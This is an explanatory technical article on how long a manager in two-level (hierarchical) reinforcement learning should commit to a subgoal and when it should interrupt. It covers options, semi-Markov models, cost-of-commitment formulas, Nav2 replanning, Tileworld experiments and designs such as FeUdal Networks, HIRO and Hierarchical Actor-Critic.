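# How long a manager should commit to a subgoal, and when it should interrupt: timing in two-level control

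## Managers, workers and the timing of decisions

In two-level control, a slower part, the manager, picks a target or subtask, and a faster part, the worker, picks the individual movements to achieve it, often hundreds for each choice the manager makes. Roboticists use this design, as do researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how programs can learn from reward at several time scales. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, traces the language of managers and workers to the "feudal" designs of Dayan and Hinton in 1993. Anyone designing such a system must decide how long the manager's choice should stand and what may overturn it sooner.

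A delivery robot in an office building might have a manager that chooses the next doorway and a worker that steers towards it with ten commands a second. Real robots have much the same arrangement. ROS 2's *Actions*, a documentation page for the open-source Robot Operating System, describes a high-level program that tells the navigation software to take the robot to a waypoint. The trip takes seconds or minutes, and the program can cancel or replace it on the way.

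### States, values and options

A few terms from reinforcement learning make the question precise. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the robot's position, the parcel's destination and which doors are open. An *action* is one steering command. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, say 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise. The *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so earlier deliveries score higher. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

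The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from s onwards if it keeps to its policy:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Q(s, o) is the same expectation with the first errand fixed. The robot starts in s, carries out errand o ("go to the east doorway"), and then chooses errands as usual. If the manager picks errand o with probability μ(s, o), then V(s) is the average of the Q(s, o) weighted by those probabilities. If the manager always picks the best errand, V(s) is the largest Q(s, o).

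Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave such errands their standard form, the *option*. An option has three parts:

- a start set I, the states in which the manager may choose it;
- a policy π, which picks the actions while it runs;
- an ending rule β, where β(s) is the probability that the option ends on arrival in state s.

Their own example resembles the delivery robot. A simulated agent moves through a grid of four rooms, and a third of its moves go in a wrong direction. Each room has two "hallway options", one for each way out. The agent can start one anywhere in the room or in the opposite hallway. The option's policy follows a shortest path to the target hallway, and β is 0 inside the room and 1 outside it. A single action also counts as a one-step option, so a manager can mix longer options with individual moves.

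Hallway options made planning much faster in this example. The planner computed values in repeated sweeps over the grid. With single moves, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep, whereas with hallway options they reached every state in two sweeps and yielded an optimal policy. Sutton and colleagues call this a particularly favourable case because the goal was itself a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner needed single moves as well as hallway options to solve the task.

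An option may never end if its ending rule depends only on the current state. For example, an option that ends only at the east doorway may run forever if someone locks the doorway. The usual remedy is a timeout, which requires the option to track how long it has been running.

### Decisions that last for varying times

The most common way to use options is *call-and-return execution*, in which the manager chooses an option and does not choose again until the option's own rule ends it. One of the manager's decisions may last 80 steps and the next 200.

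Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which each decision lasts one step and the current state and action carry all the information that bears on what comes next. Sutton and colleagues proved that choosing among options, and running each to completion, turns such a process into a *semi-Markov decision process*. The reason is fairly simple. Once the starting state and the option are known, so are the probabilities of where the option will end, how long it will take and how much reward will arrive on the way. Nothing from before the start makes a difference. The standard methods of planning and learning therefore carry over, with one change: the discount must reflect the time that passed. If the option takes d steps, collects discounted reward r and ends in state s′, then

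Q(s, o) = E[r + γᵈ V(s′)]

Here d is random, and Q depends on its spread as well as its average. Suppose the east doorway has a value of 1, the robot receives no reward on the way and γ is 0.99. The trip takes 100 steps four times out of five, and 200 steps when a crowd fills the room. Then Q is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.32. Using the average duration of 120 steps instead would give 0.30.

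The process is called semi-Markov because the Markov property holds at the moments of decision but can fail between them. A robot in the middle of the room may be heading for either doorway, so its position alone does not determine which way it will turn next. The result also depends on running each option to completion. Klissarov and colleagues point out that the semi-Markov model no longer fits once an option can be interrupted.

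### Subgoals on a clock

A *subgoal* is the target or direction that the manager gives the worker for a stretch of time. It can be used to train an option. Sutton and colleagues, for example, trained their hallway options by assigning a value of 1 to ending in the target hallway and 0 to ending anywhere else outside the room. Many later systems replace this kind of ending rule with a fixed schedule, in which the manager chooses a new subgoal every P steps. P is called the goal period (many papers write c). *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) treats this as the simplest two-level design.

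*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a manager that controls a simulated four-legged robot by giving a worker a desired change of position. The worker's reward is minus the remaining distance to the target. Between the manager's decisions, a fixed formula updates the subgoal so that the target stays in the same place. If the east doorway is 10 metres ahead and the delivery robot rolls 0.1 metres towards it, the subgoal becomes 9.9 metres.

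The two designs behave differently when the trip to the doorway is shorter or longer than the fixed period P. Suppose P is 100 steps. If the robot reaches the doorway after 60, an option would end there and the manager would choose again, whereas under the fixed period the worker stays at the doorway for the remaining 40 steps. If the trip needs 140 steps, the fixed period makes the manager choose again before the robot arrives, though it can choose the same doorway. The advantage of the fixed period is that the system doesn't need to detect arrival and every decision lasts equally long.

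Some designs fall in between, such as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), in which the worker pursues a subgoal until it reaches it or a step limit runs out. Klissarov and colleagues regard a step limit as a restricted kind of rule for ending an option, and mention a variant in which the option ends at each step with probability 1/H. This gives the same average duration as a fixed limit of H steps, but individual durations vary widely. With H at 100, about 37% of options would run for more than 100 steps.

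### Four timings

"How often does the manager decide?" can refer to at least four different quantities. The settings below are invented for the delivery robot.

| Timing | What it fixes | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment horizon | How long a goal stays in force unless something interrupts it | "East doorway" stands for up to 300 steps (30 seconds) |
| Check interval, k | How many steps pass between tests of whether to drop the goal | 10 steps (1 second) |
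| Termination | When the subtask ends by its own rule | The robot crosses the threshold, usually after 100 to 200 steps |
| Delay of an outside stop | How soon an order from outside takes effect | Half a second from the press of a button to standstill |

The commitment horizon and the check interval are the easiest quantities to confuse. A check that finds nothing wrong leaves the goal in force, so with a horizon of 300 steps and a check every 10, the system has 29 chances to drop the goal early but need not take any of them. Klissarov and colleagues treat the check interval, k, as adjustable, from the option's full duration, which gives call-and-return execution, down to 1, where the agent reconsiders at every step.

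The difference between a check and a termination is subtler, because both can return the choice to the manager. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) uses a separate function for each. The termination function determines where a subtask's score stops accumulating and which reward applies there. The decision-interruption function determines when a higher level gets to choose again. For the delivery robot, the score for "reach the east doorway" stops accumulating at the doorway, even if the manager chooses again every second and changes where the robot goes. If a programmer uses one function for both, every change to the manager's schedule also changes the worker's objective, probably unintentionally.

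A person or a monitor can also order a stop from outside, regardless of the manager's value estimates. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) models this as an operator that can be applied to any policy. When the interruption signal is on, the agent follows a separate interruption policy with a set probability, without comparing V with Q. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop that let human operators pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point.

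A manager's interrupt may take effect late or not at all. In ROS 2's programming interface, a cancellation is a request that the receiving program may accept or reject, and ZettaScale Labs warns in its documentation that sending one does not stop the action immediately. Machine-safety engineers include such delays when they calculate safe distances. The formula for mechanical power presses in ISHN's *Measuring devices keep equipment in a safe performance mode* adds the response times of the sensor and control system, the machine's stopping time, and an allowance for factors such as brake wear. It multiplies the total by a hand speed of 63 inches per second, so every extra tenth of a second adds 6.3 inches to the safe distance.

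That sum depends a good deal on where the order enters the system. If the delivery robot moves at one metre per second and a stop has to wait for the manager's next check, the robot may travel a metre before it begins to brake. If the stop has to wait until the robot reaches the doorway, it may travel the length of the room. The *Collision Monitor* in Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, avoids both waits because it sits below the planner and the steering controller and filters the speed commands on their way to the wheels. It takes about 4 to 5 milliseconds to process a laser scan of 360 points. Sensors trigger this stop, but a button pressed by a person could act at the same level.

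### Long commitments with frequent checks

Nav2's developers ran into the conflict between commitment and responsiveness in practice. In *[Nav2] Feedback Required*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, a maintainer described robots that face two corridors of nearly equal length. A robot that replans frequently will start toward one corridor, switch to the other, turn around, and keep alternating. Replanning less frequently prevents this but makes the robot slower to react to a blocked passage.

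The proposed fix was to separate the two timings. The robot would refresh its path only every 15 seconds, but it would also check whether the current path was still clear and, if not, replan immediately, at most once a second. The maintainer said he had chosen 15 seconds more or less arbitrarily, and cut it to 10 after some simulation. In the documented version, Nav2's *Navigate To Pose With Consistent Replanning And If Path Becomes Invalid*, the robot computes a new path if the old one has become invalid, if the goal has changed or if 10 seconds have passed. For the delivery robot, this means a commitment horizon of 100 steps with a check every 10. On a quiet evening every check passes, so the robot behaves as it would without them. When a cart blocks the corridor, the robot has a new path about a second later.

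This is engineering experience, not backed by published measurements, and users on the forum disagreed about the numbers. One wanted 5 seconds. Another made the better objection that people want a robot to stick to its plan unless there is an important reason to change, and that a timer achieves this only indirectly, since it works only if the robot makes enough progress before the next replanning to settle the choice of route. This can fail if, for instance, robots share maps and receive updates about corridors they cannot see. The maintainer hoped to make the scheme Nav2's default, but the main tree in Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* still replans once a second. Within 4 metres of the goal, however, it keeps the current path as long as that path is clear, because replanning at close range tends to send robots round in needless loops.

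### Why neither extreme is right in general

A long commitment spreads the computation for one decision over many steps, makes movement coherent, and lets a learning agent explore further than it would by choosing separately at each step. However, it also delays the manager's response to changes. For example, a delivery robot that never reconsiders its subgoal will drive all the way to a doorway even if someone locks the door after it sets out.

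Reconsidering at every step does no harm if the values are correct and decisions take no time or computation. Sutton and colleagues proved that dropping an option whenever Q(s, o) falls below V(s) never makes the outcome worse under these conditions. The case for commitment therefore depends on how real systems fail to meet them. A manager that needs half a second to choose a doorway cannot choose ten times a second. A system that is still learning its options can also learn to end every one after a single step if nothing restrains interruption, which eliminates the hierarchy.

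Errors in the value estimates also affect how long a manager should commit. Suppose the delivery robot is midway between two equally good doorways, each 100 steps away, with γ at 0.99. One step east brings it closer to the east doorway and further from the west one, making east about 2% more valuable. If each estimate can be wrong by 5% in either direction, the next comparison is close to random, and the robot may well turn back. After ten committed steps, the gap is about 22%, and errors of that size can no longer reverse the choice. Ten steps take one second, which is a small delay if somebody does lock the door. With errors of 20%, the robot would have to commit for more than two seconds, which might already be too long to go without a check in a corridor full of people.

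## Estimating what a longer commitment costs

A designer can put rough numbers on this trade-off before choosing a horizon. Let K be the cost of one decision by the manager, so that deciding every P steps costs K/P per step. Harmful changes, such as someone locking a door on the robot's route, arrive at a rate of r per step, and each costs d per step until the manager next decides. A change is equally likely to come at any point in the period, so on average it does harm for P/2 steps. The total cost per step is therefore

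C(P) = K/P + r·d·P/2

Setting the derivative, −K/P² + r·d/2, to zero gives the best period:

P = √(2K / (r·d))

With K = 1, r = 0.02 and d = 1, the best period is 10 steps.

| Period P | Cost of deciding | Cost of delay | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.400 | 0.425 |

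The curve is fairly flat around the minimum. Halving or doubling the best period gives a value only 25% above the minimum, and because of the square root, it takes a fourfold error in r to put the period that far off. Crude estimates are therefore often good enough, though deciding at every step gives five times the minimum here.

Suppose the delivery robot stands still for half a second while the manager runs, so K is 5 steps. If a blocked route turns up once in 1,000 steps, and each step towards it wastes two (one out, one back), the best period is √(10/0.002), or about 71 steps. These numbers are invented, but a designer could measure each of them, though r is probably the hardest. One way to estimate r is to replay logged trips, run the manager at every step and count how often it would have changed the goal, but errors in its value estimates will inflate that count. K should also include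 the time lost turning round after a needless switch, and any time a person spends approving each goal.

Thinking time is easy to leave out of K. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, trained a simple agent to choose among five ways of deliberating, from a quick guess (0.2 seconds) to slow, accurate thought (5 seconds), on tasks with deadlines of 0.3 to 8 seconds. When the clock was paused for deliberation during training, the agent learned to pick the slowest mode about 94% of the time, and it missed 79% of its deadlines once deliberation took time. An agent trained with the clock running used the slowest mode 21% of the time and missed no deadlines.

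### Where the square root fails

The formula assumes that changes arrive at a steady rate, that harm builds up evenly and that the next decision ends it.

Some of the harm from a longer commitment is permanent. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A vision-language model commits to four moves without looking at the board in between, miscounts, and on the third move pushes a box into a corner, from which no later move can free it.

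One way to model this is to suppose that each change causes a single loss F unless the manager decides within L steps. With a period of L or less, the manager always decides in time and pays only for its decisions. With a longer period it is too late for a share 1 − L/P of the changes, and the cost per step is

K/P + r·F·(1 − L/P)

If K is less than r·F·L, the best period is exactly L. If K is greater, it is best never to reconsider and to accept the resulting losses. With K = 1, r = 0.02, F = 20 and L = 5, the total loss per step is 0.20 for a period of 5 and 0.30 for a period of 10. So when harm is permanent, average delay is a poor guide, and the designer mainly needs to know the shortest deadline.

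Li, Yang and colleagues found that the best fixed commitment in Sokoban was 8 moves, the longest they tried. In a sliding-tile puzzle it was only 3, even though every move in that puzzle is reversible. The likely reason is that they allowed only 6 decisions per game in Sokoban and 15 in the sliding puzzle. A hard cap on decisions acts like a very high K. Six decisions of four moves each make 24 moves, which may not be enough to finish a game of Sokoban.

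The harm from a change can also grow until the manager responds, as when a queue builds up behind a stalled robot. If a change does d of harm in the first step, 2d in the second and so on, a wait of w steps does about d·w²/2 in total. Averaged over the period, this is d·P²/6 per change, and the best period becomes the cube root of 3K/(r·d). With the numbers from the table, the best period is 5.3 steps instead of 10. Too long a period also does much more harm, and at P = 40 the cost per step is 5.36 instead of 0.425.

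If changes are clustered and their harms simply add up, a fixed period has the same average cost as before but is no longer a good design. Suppose all the changes come in a busy quarter of the day, at a rate of 0.08 per step. The average rate is still 0.02, so the best fixed period is still 10 and still costs 0.20. A manager with access to the time of day can decide every 5 steps in the busy quarter and not at all in the rest, which lowers the average cost to 0.10. This assumes that access to the time of day adds no cost, which may well be true.

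### Errors in the manager's model

A manager that plans with an imperfect model will also go wrong in a world where nothing unexpected happens. Suppose the prediction is exact when the manager decides, and the cost of its error then grows by g with each step. The average over a period is g·P/2, so the error simply joins the cost of delay:

P = √(2K / (r·d + g))

With g = 0.06 and the other numbers as before, the best period falls from 10 steps to 5.

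Assuming steady growth may be too optimistic. If a planner gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets h moves in a row right with probability pʰ, which is 66% for p = 0.95 and h = 8. Li, Yang and colleagues measured how often their model's move sequences stayed on an optimal path in the two puzzles, and at the longer lengths the rate fell below pʰ. Later moves in a blind sequence were therefore less reliable than the first, so a designer who extrapolates from one-step accuracy will set the horizon too long.

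*The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), formalises this trade-off. It starts from the deliberation cost, a penalty at each option boundary that Harb, Bacon and colleagues use in training in *When Waiting Is Not an Option*. A higher deliberation cost favours longer options, but small errors in an approximate model compound along a long option and degrade the plan. The paper defines a *commitment loss* that expresses the balance between deliberation cost and model error as a function of the option's duration. It then derives the best termination behaviour for two sources of error, given the deliberation cost and the scale of the error.

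One source of error is that the manager fits its model to a limited sample by maximum likelihood. The resulting statistical error interacts with the option's duration. The other source is an outside input that the manager observes only at option boundaries. For the delivery robot, this might be the number of people in the next corridor, which a building camera reports only when the manager queries it. The input keeps changing between reports, so the plan matches the real corridor less and less closely.

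In the simple formula, more data makes g smaller, so a system could start with short commitments and lengthen them as its model improves. When an input drifts at random, its expected squared error grows in proportion to time. If the harm is proportional to that squared error, drift adds a constant to g, and the square-root rule still holds.

### A bound for repeated actions

The formulas above rest on guesses about how harm builds up. Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020), in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general limit for the simplest kind of commitment, in which an agent chooses an action and repeats it for P steps. Compared with choosing afresh at every step, a policy's average loss of value is at most

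γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − γᴾ⁻¹)/(1 − γᴾ) × D

D is the expected value an agent loses by repeating its old action once instead of choosing again, averaged over the situations in which it would be repeating an action.

The middle factor is 0 when P is 1. With γ at 0.99, it is 0.50 at P = 2, 0.90 at P = 10 and 0.98 at P = 40. This is close to (P − 1)/P, the share of steps on which the agent repeats an old choice. The bound rises steeply over the first few steps and then hardly at all, because it counts the same worst-case damage for every repeated step, however old the choice.

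Without further assumptions D can be so large that the bound is useless even at P = 2. If an environment can change completely in one step, a good action may be a terrible one a moment later. Metelli and colleagues therefore add smoothness conditions:

- Similar states and actions lead to similar next states (with constant Lₛ) and similar rewards (Lᵣ).
- The policy chooses similar actions in similar states (Lₚ).
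- The state moves by no more than Lₜ on average in one step, whatever the agent does.

Each constant is a maximum ratio or distance, so smaller means smoother. Under these conditions

D ≤ Lᵣ/(1 − γM) × [(Lₚ + 1)·Lₜ + σ]

where M is the larger of Lₛ + 1 and Lₛ(1 + Lₚ), and σ is the typical distance between two actions that the policy might draw in the same state. For a deterministic policy σ is 0 and the bound is proportional to Lₜ. Halving the speed at which the state changes halves the bound on the loss.

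The result holds only if γM is below 1, which is a severe restriction. Two delivery robots that start a metre apart and make the same move end up a metre apart, so Lₛ is at least 1, M is at least 2 and γ must be below 0.5. Most control problems use a γ of 0.9 or more. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which properties matter than for computing a horizon. It also assumes a repeated action, whereas a worker with a fixed subgoal keeps adjusting its actions. For a manager, the relevant speed is probably how fast the best *subgoal* changes, which is often much slower than the speed of the robot.

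Repetition also helps an agent learn from a fixed set of data, because the effect of a longer action is easier to distinguish from noise. Metelli and colleagues split the total loss into a part from repetition, whose bound grows with P, and a part from imperfect learning, whose bound shrinks with P, other things being equal. In their experiments the best P varied a lot between tasks. For balancing a pole on a cart, the average return was 170 when the agent chose at every step, 240 when it held each action for 4 steps, and 10 when it held each for 8. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best setting was 64, the longest they tried. The flat curve of the simple model can be misleading, since doubling the best period for the cart eliminated almost all of the return, because the pole stays down once it falls.

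They also offer a way to choose P from logged data, without new trials. The algorithm learns a value function for each candidate P from the same data. It scores each candidate by its predicted return, minus a penalty for how much the value estimates still shift when learning runs a little longer. This method picked the best candidate every time on the cart, but on Hopper it fell short of the best return of 73.4 by an average of 5.3.

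### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers on planning agents studied the same question well before most of this work. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and vanish and an agent earns points by filling them. They used several types of environment to compare *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity.

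Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran a similar comparison on a grid 20 cells wide, where the agent only had to reach a hole to score. They measured effectiveness, the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved. They varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80 and had the agent spend 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps making each plan. Each of the 25 trials lasted 15,000 steps.

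When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds and the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28. This agrees with the role of r in the simple formula, though it is a little odd that the bold agent ever did better when reconsidering took no time. Perhaps the cautious agent turned towards new holes too readily, since both agents always head for the closest hole and do not plan a route through several. As planning time increased, the cautious agent's performance fell the most. When planning takes four steps, the cautious agent plans again after every move, so it spends 80% of its time standing still.

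Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent. It estimates the distance to the nearest new hole by dividing the average distance across the grid by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 and it expects two new holes, the estimate is 5, so it keeps going towards a hole 3 cells away but reconsiders one 7 cells away. When planning took no time, this agent beat both fixed agents at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent but moved much less.

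The adaptive agent committed less when the world changed faster, which is consistent with the formula. It also committed less when planning took longer, which is the opposite of what the formula implies. Schut and Wooldridge argue that more can change during a longer planning period, so the agent should replan sooner. More does change, but the agent's rule counts new holes and includes no penalty for planning, so it could hardly have responded differently. The result is therefore weak evidence that managers with slow planners should reconsider more often.

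Pollack ran a larger replication, reported in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, in a richer Tileworld with fuel, stockpiles and tiles of different shapes. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. More committed agents tended to do better. The advantage of the most committed agent over the least committed rose with the rate of change, peaked and then fell, but never became negative. It was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates.

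Pollack attributes the curve to two opposing effects. In a slow world, an agent has time to think about everything, so commitment saves little. As the world speeds up, each pause to think does more harm, but so does each opportunity that a committed agent ignores. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

Two differences may explain why the ranking reversed for Schut and Wooldridge but not for Pollack. Thinking took time in her experiment, whereas planning took no time in the one where the ranking reversed at 28. Her method also lets a sufficiently important new option override the commitment, so even a strongly committed agent can abandon its plan for such an option, while the bold agent can't. I would not compare the rates of change in the two experiments, because their worlds have different tasks and scales.

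### Waiting for a task to finish

Li, Cao and colleagues isolated the effect of delay in a two-level patrol task. A simulated agent moves between checkpoints at the four corners of an 8-by-8 grid and earns 1 point for each one it handles, which takes 20 ticks. Alarms go off at distant checkpoints with deadlines of 14 to 22 ticks. Answering an alarm takes the travel time plus 2 ticks and earns 25 points, while missing one loses 20. One agent can revise its decision at every tick. The other, called Loop, has the same skills but decides only when its current module, a trip or a checkpoint job, is complete.

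In one recorded run, an alarm goes off at tick 13 with a deadline of 20 ticks, while Loop has 12 ticks of checkpoint work left. By tick 16, Loop has 9 ticks of work left and the alarm has 17, so 8 will remain when Loop is free. (The paper's caption gives 11, which does not fit its own countdown.) The nearest other corner is 7 cells away and Loop would need at least 9 ticks, so this alarm was lost from the moment it went off. In the other agent's recorded run, an alarm with 19 ticks to go appears when the agent has 18 ticks of work left, and the agent leaves at once. Finishing the work first would have left it one tick before the deadline.

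In a second version, handling a checkpoint has two or three phases, and abandoning one carries a penalty of 1 to 7 points. Alarms are rarer but have shorter deadlines, of 7 to 12 ticks. Li, Cao and colleagues added two hand-written rules for interrupting. The simple rule uses the current phase and the time left on the alarm, and the detailed rule also takes into account distance, progress and the penalty for interrupting.

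| Version | How the agent decides | Mean return | Alarms resolved | Alarms expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-tick job | At any tick, learned | 896.6 | 90.9% | 8.0% |
| | At module boundaries (Loop) | −163.5 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Two phases | At any tick, learned | 175.1 | 62.8% | 36.5% |
| | At any tick, detailed rule | 25.1 | 53.9% | 45.4% |
| | At any tick, simple rule | −156.5 | 47.6% | 51.6% |
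| | At phase boundaries (Loop) | −345.0 | 34.9% | 64.4% |
| Three phases | At any tick, learned | 143.3 | 62.4% | 36.8% |
| | At any tick, detailed rule | 68.8 | 57.2% | 42.0% |
| | At any tick, simple rule | −101.0 | 48.4% | 50.8% |
| | At phase boundaries (Loop) | −298.7 | 37.5% | 61.7% |

The deadline model from earlier in this section would have roughly predicted Loop's losses. An average alarm allows 18 ticks, and answering one at an adjacent corner takes 9, which leaves 9 ticks to spare. An agent that is busy for 20 ticks at a time will start too late for 1 − 9/20, or 55%, of such alarms. Loop lost 47%. The estimate ignores alarms at the opposite corner and alarms during the shorter trips between checkpoints, so the close match is partly luck.

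The first version is about as favorable to interruption as it could be, because reconsidering carries no penalty and answering an alarm rather than missing it is worth 45 points, while a checkpoint is worth 1. The second version is more informative because it penalizes interruptions. With two phases, the detailed rule alone closed 71% of the gap between Loop and the learned policy, and with three phases it closed 83%, so most of the benefit came from being able to interrupt at all with a sensible rule. With two phases, the simple rule lost slightly more points to interruption penalties than the learned policy did (63.7 against 61.7) and still resolved far fewer alarms. Each learned result comes from a single training run, and the paper's narrow confidence intervals cover only variation between test episodes.

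Li, Cao and colleagues also tested language models on tasks where new work arrives during other work. In one, an assistant writes a long document while emails with deadlines come in. With DeepSeek-V3.2 sorting the emails, the assistant missed 53% of the deadlines when it checked for emails only between units of writing. Checking every 15 time units reduced this to 44%, and interrupting whenever an email arrived reduced it to 31%, with almost no loss on the document. The 15-unit interval was a poor choice, because urgent emails had deadlines of 5 to 15 units and many would expire before the next check. Checking every 5 units might have done much better.

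A cooking task supports that suspicion. The model had to tutor a student while watching a dish. It finished 92% of dishes successfully when it checked every 40 ticks, 94% when it got an immediate signal, and 27% when it looked only after each tutoring problem. With several dishes at once, checking every 40 ticks saved only 72% of those with strict time limits, compared with 75% when the model didn't check during tutoring and 94% with immediate signals.

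## Choosing a fixed period between goals

Most systems with a fixed goal period, P, are *goal-conditioned*. The worker receives the current goal as an input along with the state, so one worker can pursue any goal the manager gives it. Three designs from 2017 and 2018 shaped this approach, and each has a horizon setting with a different meaning.

### FeUdal Networks: a rolling horizon

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on Atari games and 3D mazes. Its manager emits a new goal at every step, rather than holding one goal for its full horizon, c, of 10 steps. Each goal is a direction in a learned summary of the state, and the network adds up the goals from the last c steps before passing them to the worker.

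A change of goal therefore takes effect gradually. If the delivery robot's manager switched from "north" to "east", the sum would point roughly northeast after five steps and east after ten. If it switched from east to west, the old and new goals would nearly cancel out halfway through. The worker calculates its preference for each action as a product with the summed goal, so a sum near zero would make the preferences nearly equal and its choice close to random.

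The horizon also enters the training of both levels. When an outcome is better than expected, the manager's update turns the goal towards the change in state that followed over the next c steps, and when it is worse, away from it. The worker's reward for following goals is

r = (1/c) × Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i from 1 to c

The cosine is 1 if the state has moved exactly in the direction the manager gave i steps ago, 0 if it has moved at right angles to that direction, and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. The worker also receives the game's own reward, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much following goals counts relative to that reward. A worker trained only to follow goals did worse.

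Vezhnevets and colleagues tested only one other horizon, c = 1. The agent did worse, but their other changes, such as giving the worker absolute targets instead of directions, hurt it more. In the full design, the manager's memory has ten parts, each updated once every ten steps. When they replaced it with an ordinary memory, learning failed completely. Some of the benefit of a slow manager may therefore come from remembering over long spans rather than from holding goals.

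A transfer experiment is more useful to someone setting a period. Vezhnevets and colleagues took an agent trained to repeat each action for four frames of the game, let it act on every frame, and multiplied c by four so that the horizon covered the same amount of game time. After further training, this agent beat those trained from scratch at the new rate. A designer should therefore choose a period in seconds and convert it to steps. If the delivery robot goes from 10 commands a second to 20, a period of 100 steps should become 200.

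### HIRO: a goal held for c steps

The four-legged robot of Nachum and colleagues, described earlier, uses a design called HIRO, in which the manager really does hold a goal for c steps. In symbols, the goal gₜ becomes sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁ as the worker moves from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and the worker's reward, minus the distance still to go, is

r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

HIRO's main contribution is a way to reuse old data after the worker has changed. The manager learns from stored records, each containing a state, the goal it set there, and what had happened c steps later. Early in training, the manager may set a goal of 10 metres east while the poorly trained worker moves 2 metres north. Once the worker has improved, that record is misleading, because the same goal would now lead somewhere else. HIRO replaces the recorded goal with one that would make the current worker likely to take the recorded actions.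 It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. It picks the one for which the worker's actions would differ least from the recorded ones, summed over all c steps. A longer period presumably makes this harder, since one goal has to account for more actions.

Training without this correction went quite well on the easier tasks. The correction mattered on Ant Push, where the robot must push a block out of its way, and Ant Fall, where it must push a block into a gap and walk across. Nachum and colleagues trained the manager once every 10 steps and did not report comparing different values of c.

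Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, point out that when relabelling changes a goal, the goal that the manager originally chose receives no direct value update. Their method learns the value of any specified goal and takes the number of steps left in the period as an input. With a period of 10 steps, a goal that has been in force for 4 steps has 6 left, and its value can differ from that of the same goal with 10 left, so a system that ignores the remaining time mixes the two values.

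Liu and Jing report 32.8% success on Ant Fall, compared with 9.6% for their own implementation of HIRO, a gain of 23 percentage points (interval 9 to 39) over five paired runs. However, Nachum and colleagues originally reported 66% for HIRO on a task of the same name with the same number of training steps, using the best policy from each run. Differences in implementation and scoring may therefore matter more than the improvement, and the same caution applies to other papers that use HIRO as a baseline.

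### Hierarchical Actor-Critic: a limit with an early exit

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, treated the period as a maximum. In Hierarchical Actor-Critic, their design, the worker has at most H steps to reach a subgoal, and if it arrives sooner, the manager immediately chooses another. The worker's reward is −1 for each step until it reaches the subgoal and 0 when it does, so it learns to take the shortest path.

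This design also rewrites old records, but more simply than HIRO. If the manager asked for A and the worker ended up at B, the system changes the record to show that the manager asked for B. The manager learns as if its worker were already perfect. Rewriting alone would teach the manager nothing about goals that are out of reach, so the system also tests a subgoal in 30% of cases. During a test, the worker follows its current policy without random exploration, and the manager receives a reward of −H if the worker misses. When Levy and colleagues removed the tests, the manager learned to set goals that no worker could reach in H steps. When they penalised every miss, including those during random exploration, performance also fell, probably because the manager became too cautious and set goals too close together.

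Levy and colleagues used an H of 10 with three levels and generally 20 to 30 with two. Because the limits multiply across levels, a goal from the top of three levels can last for 10 × 10 = 100 steps, and the whole attempt for 1,000. With two levels, the whole attempt can last for 400 to 900 steps, so the larger H roughly makes up for the missing level. They reported no sweep of H. Their two-level agent learned faster than HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, but it also reused its data differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the early exit.

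The rewriting is valid only if the manager's reward doesn't depend on the route. Liu and Jing give the example of two workers that reach the same place, but one collects a reward of 1 on the way and the other collects 10. A delivery robot's reward would also depend on its route if the robot were penalized for battery use or for brushing past people.

### Tests of different periods

More recent papers do vary the period. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, added a bonus to the HIRO design that encourages the manager to choose goals with predictable outcomes. They tried periods of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps on Ant Maze, a walk through a U-shaped corridor. The robot finished fastest with 10, learned about as well with 20, and learned unstably with 50 or more. They argue that 5 steps give the worker too little time to do anything complex, and that with 50 or more, the manager, the worker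 and the estimate of predictability become poorly synchronized.

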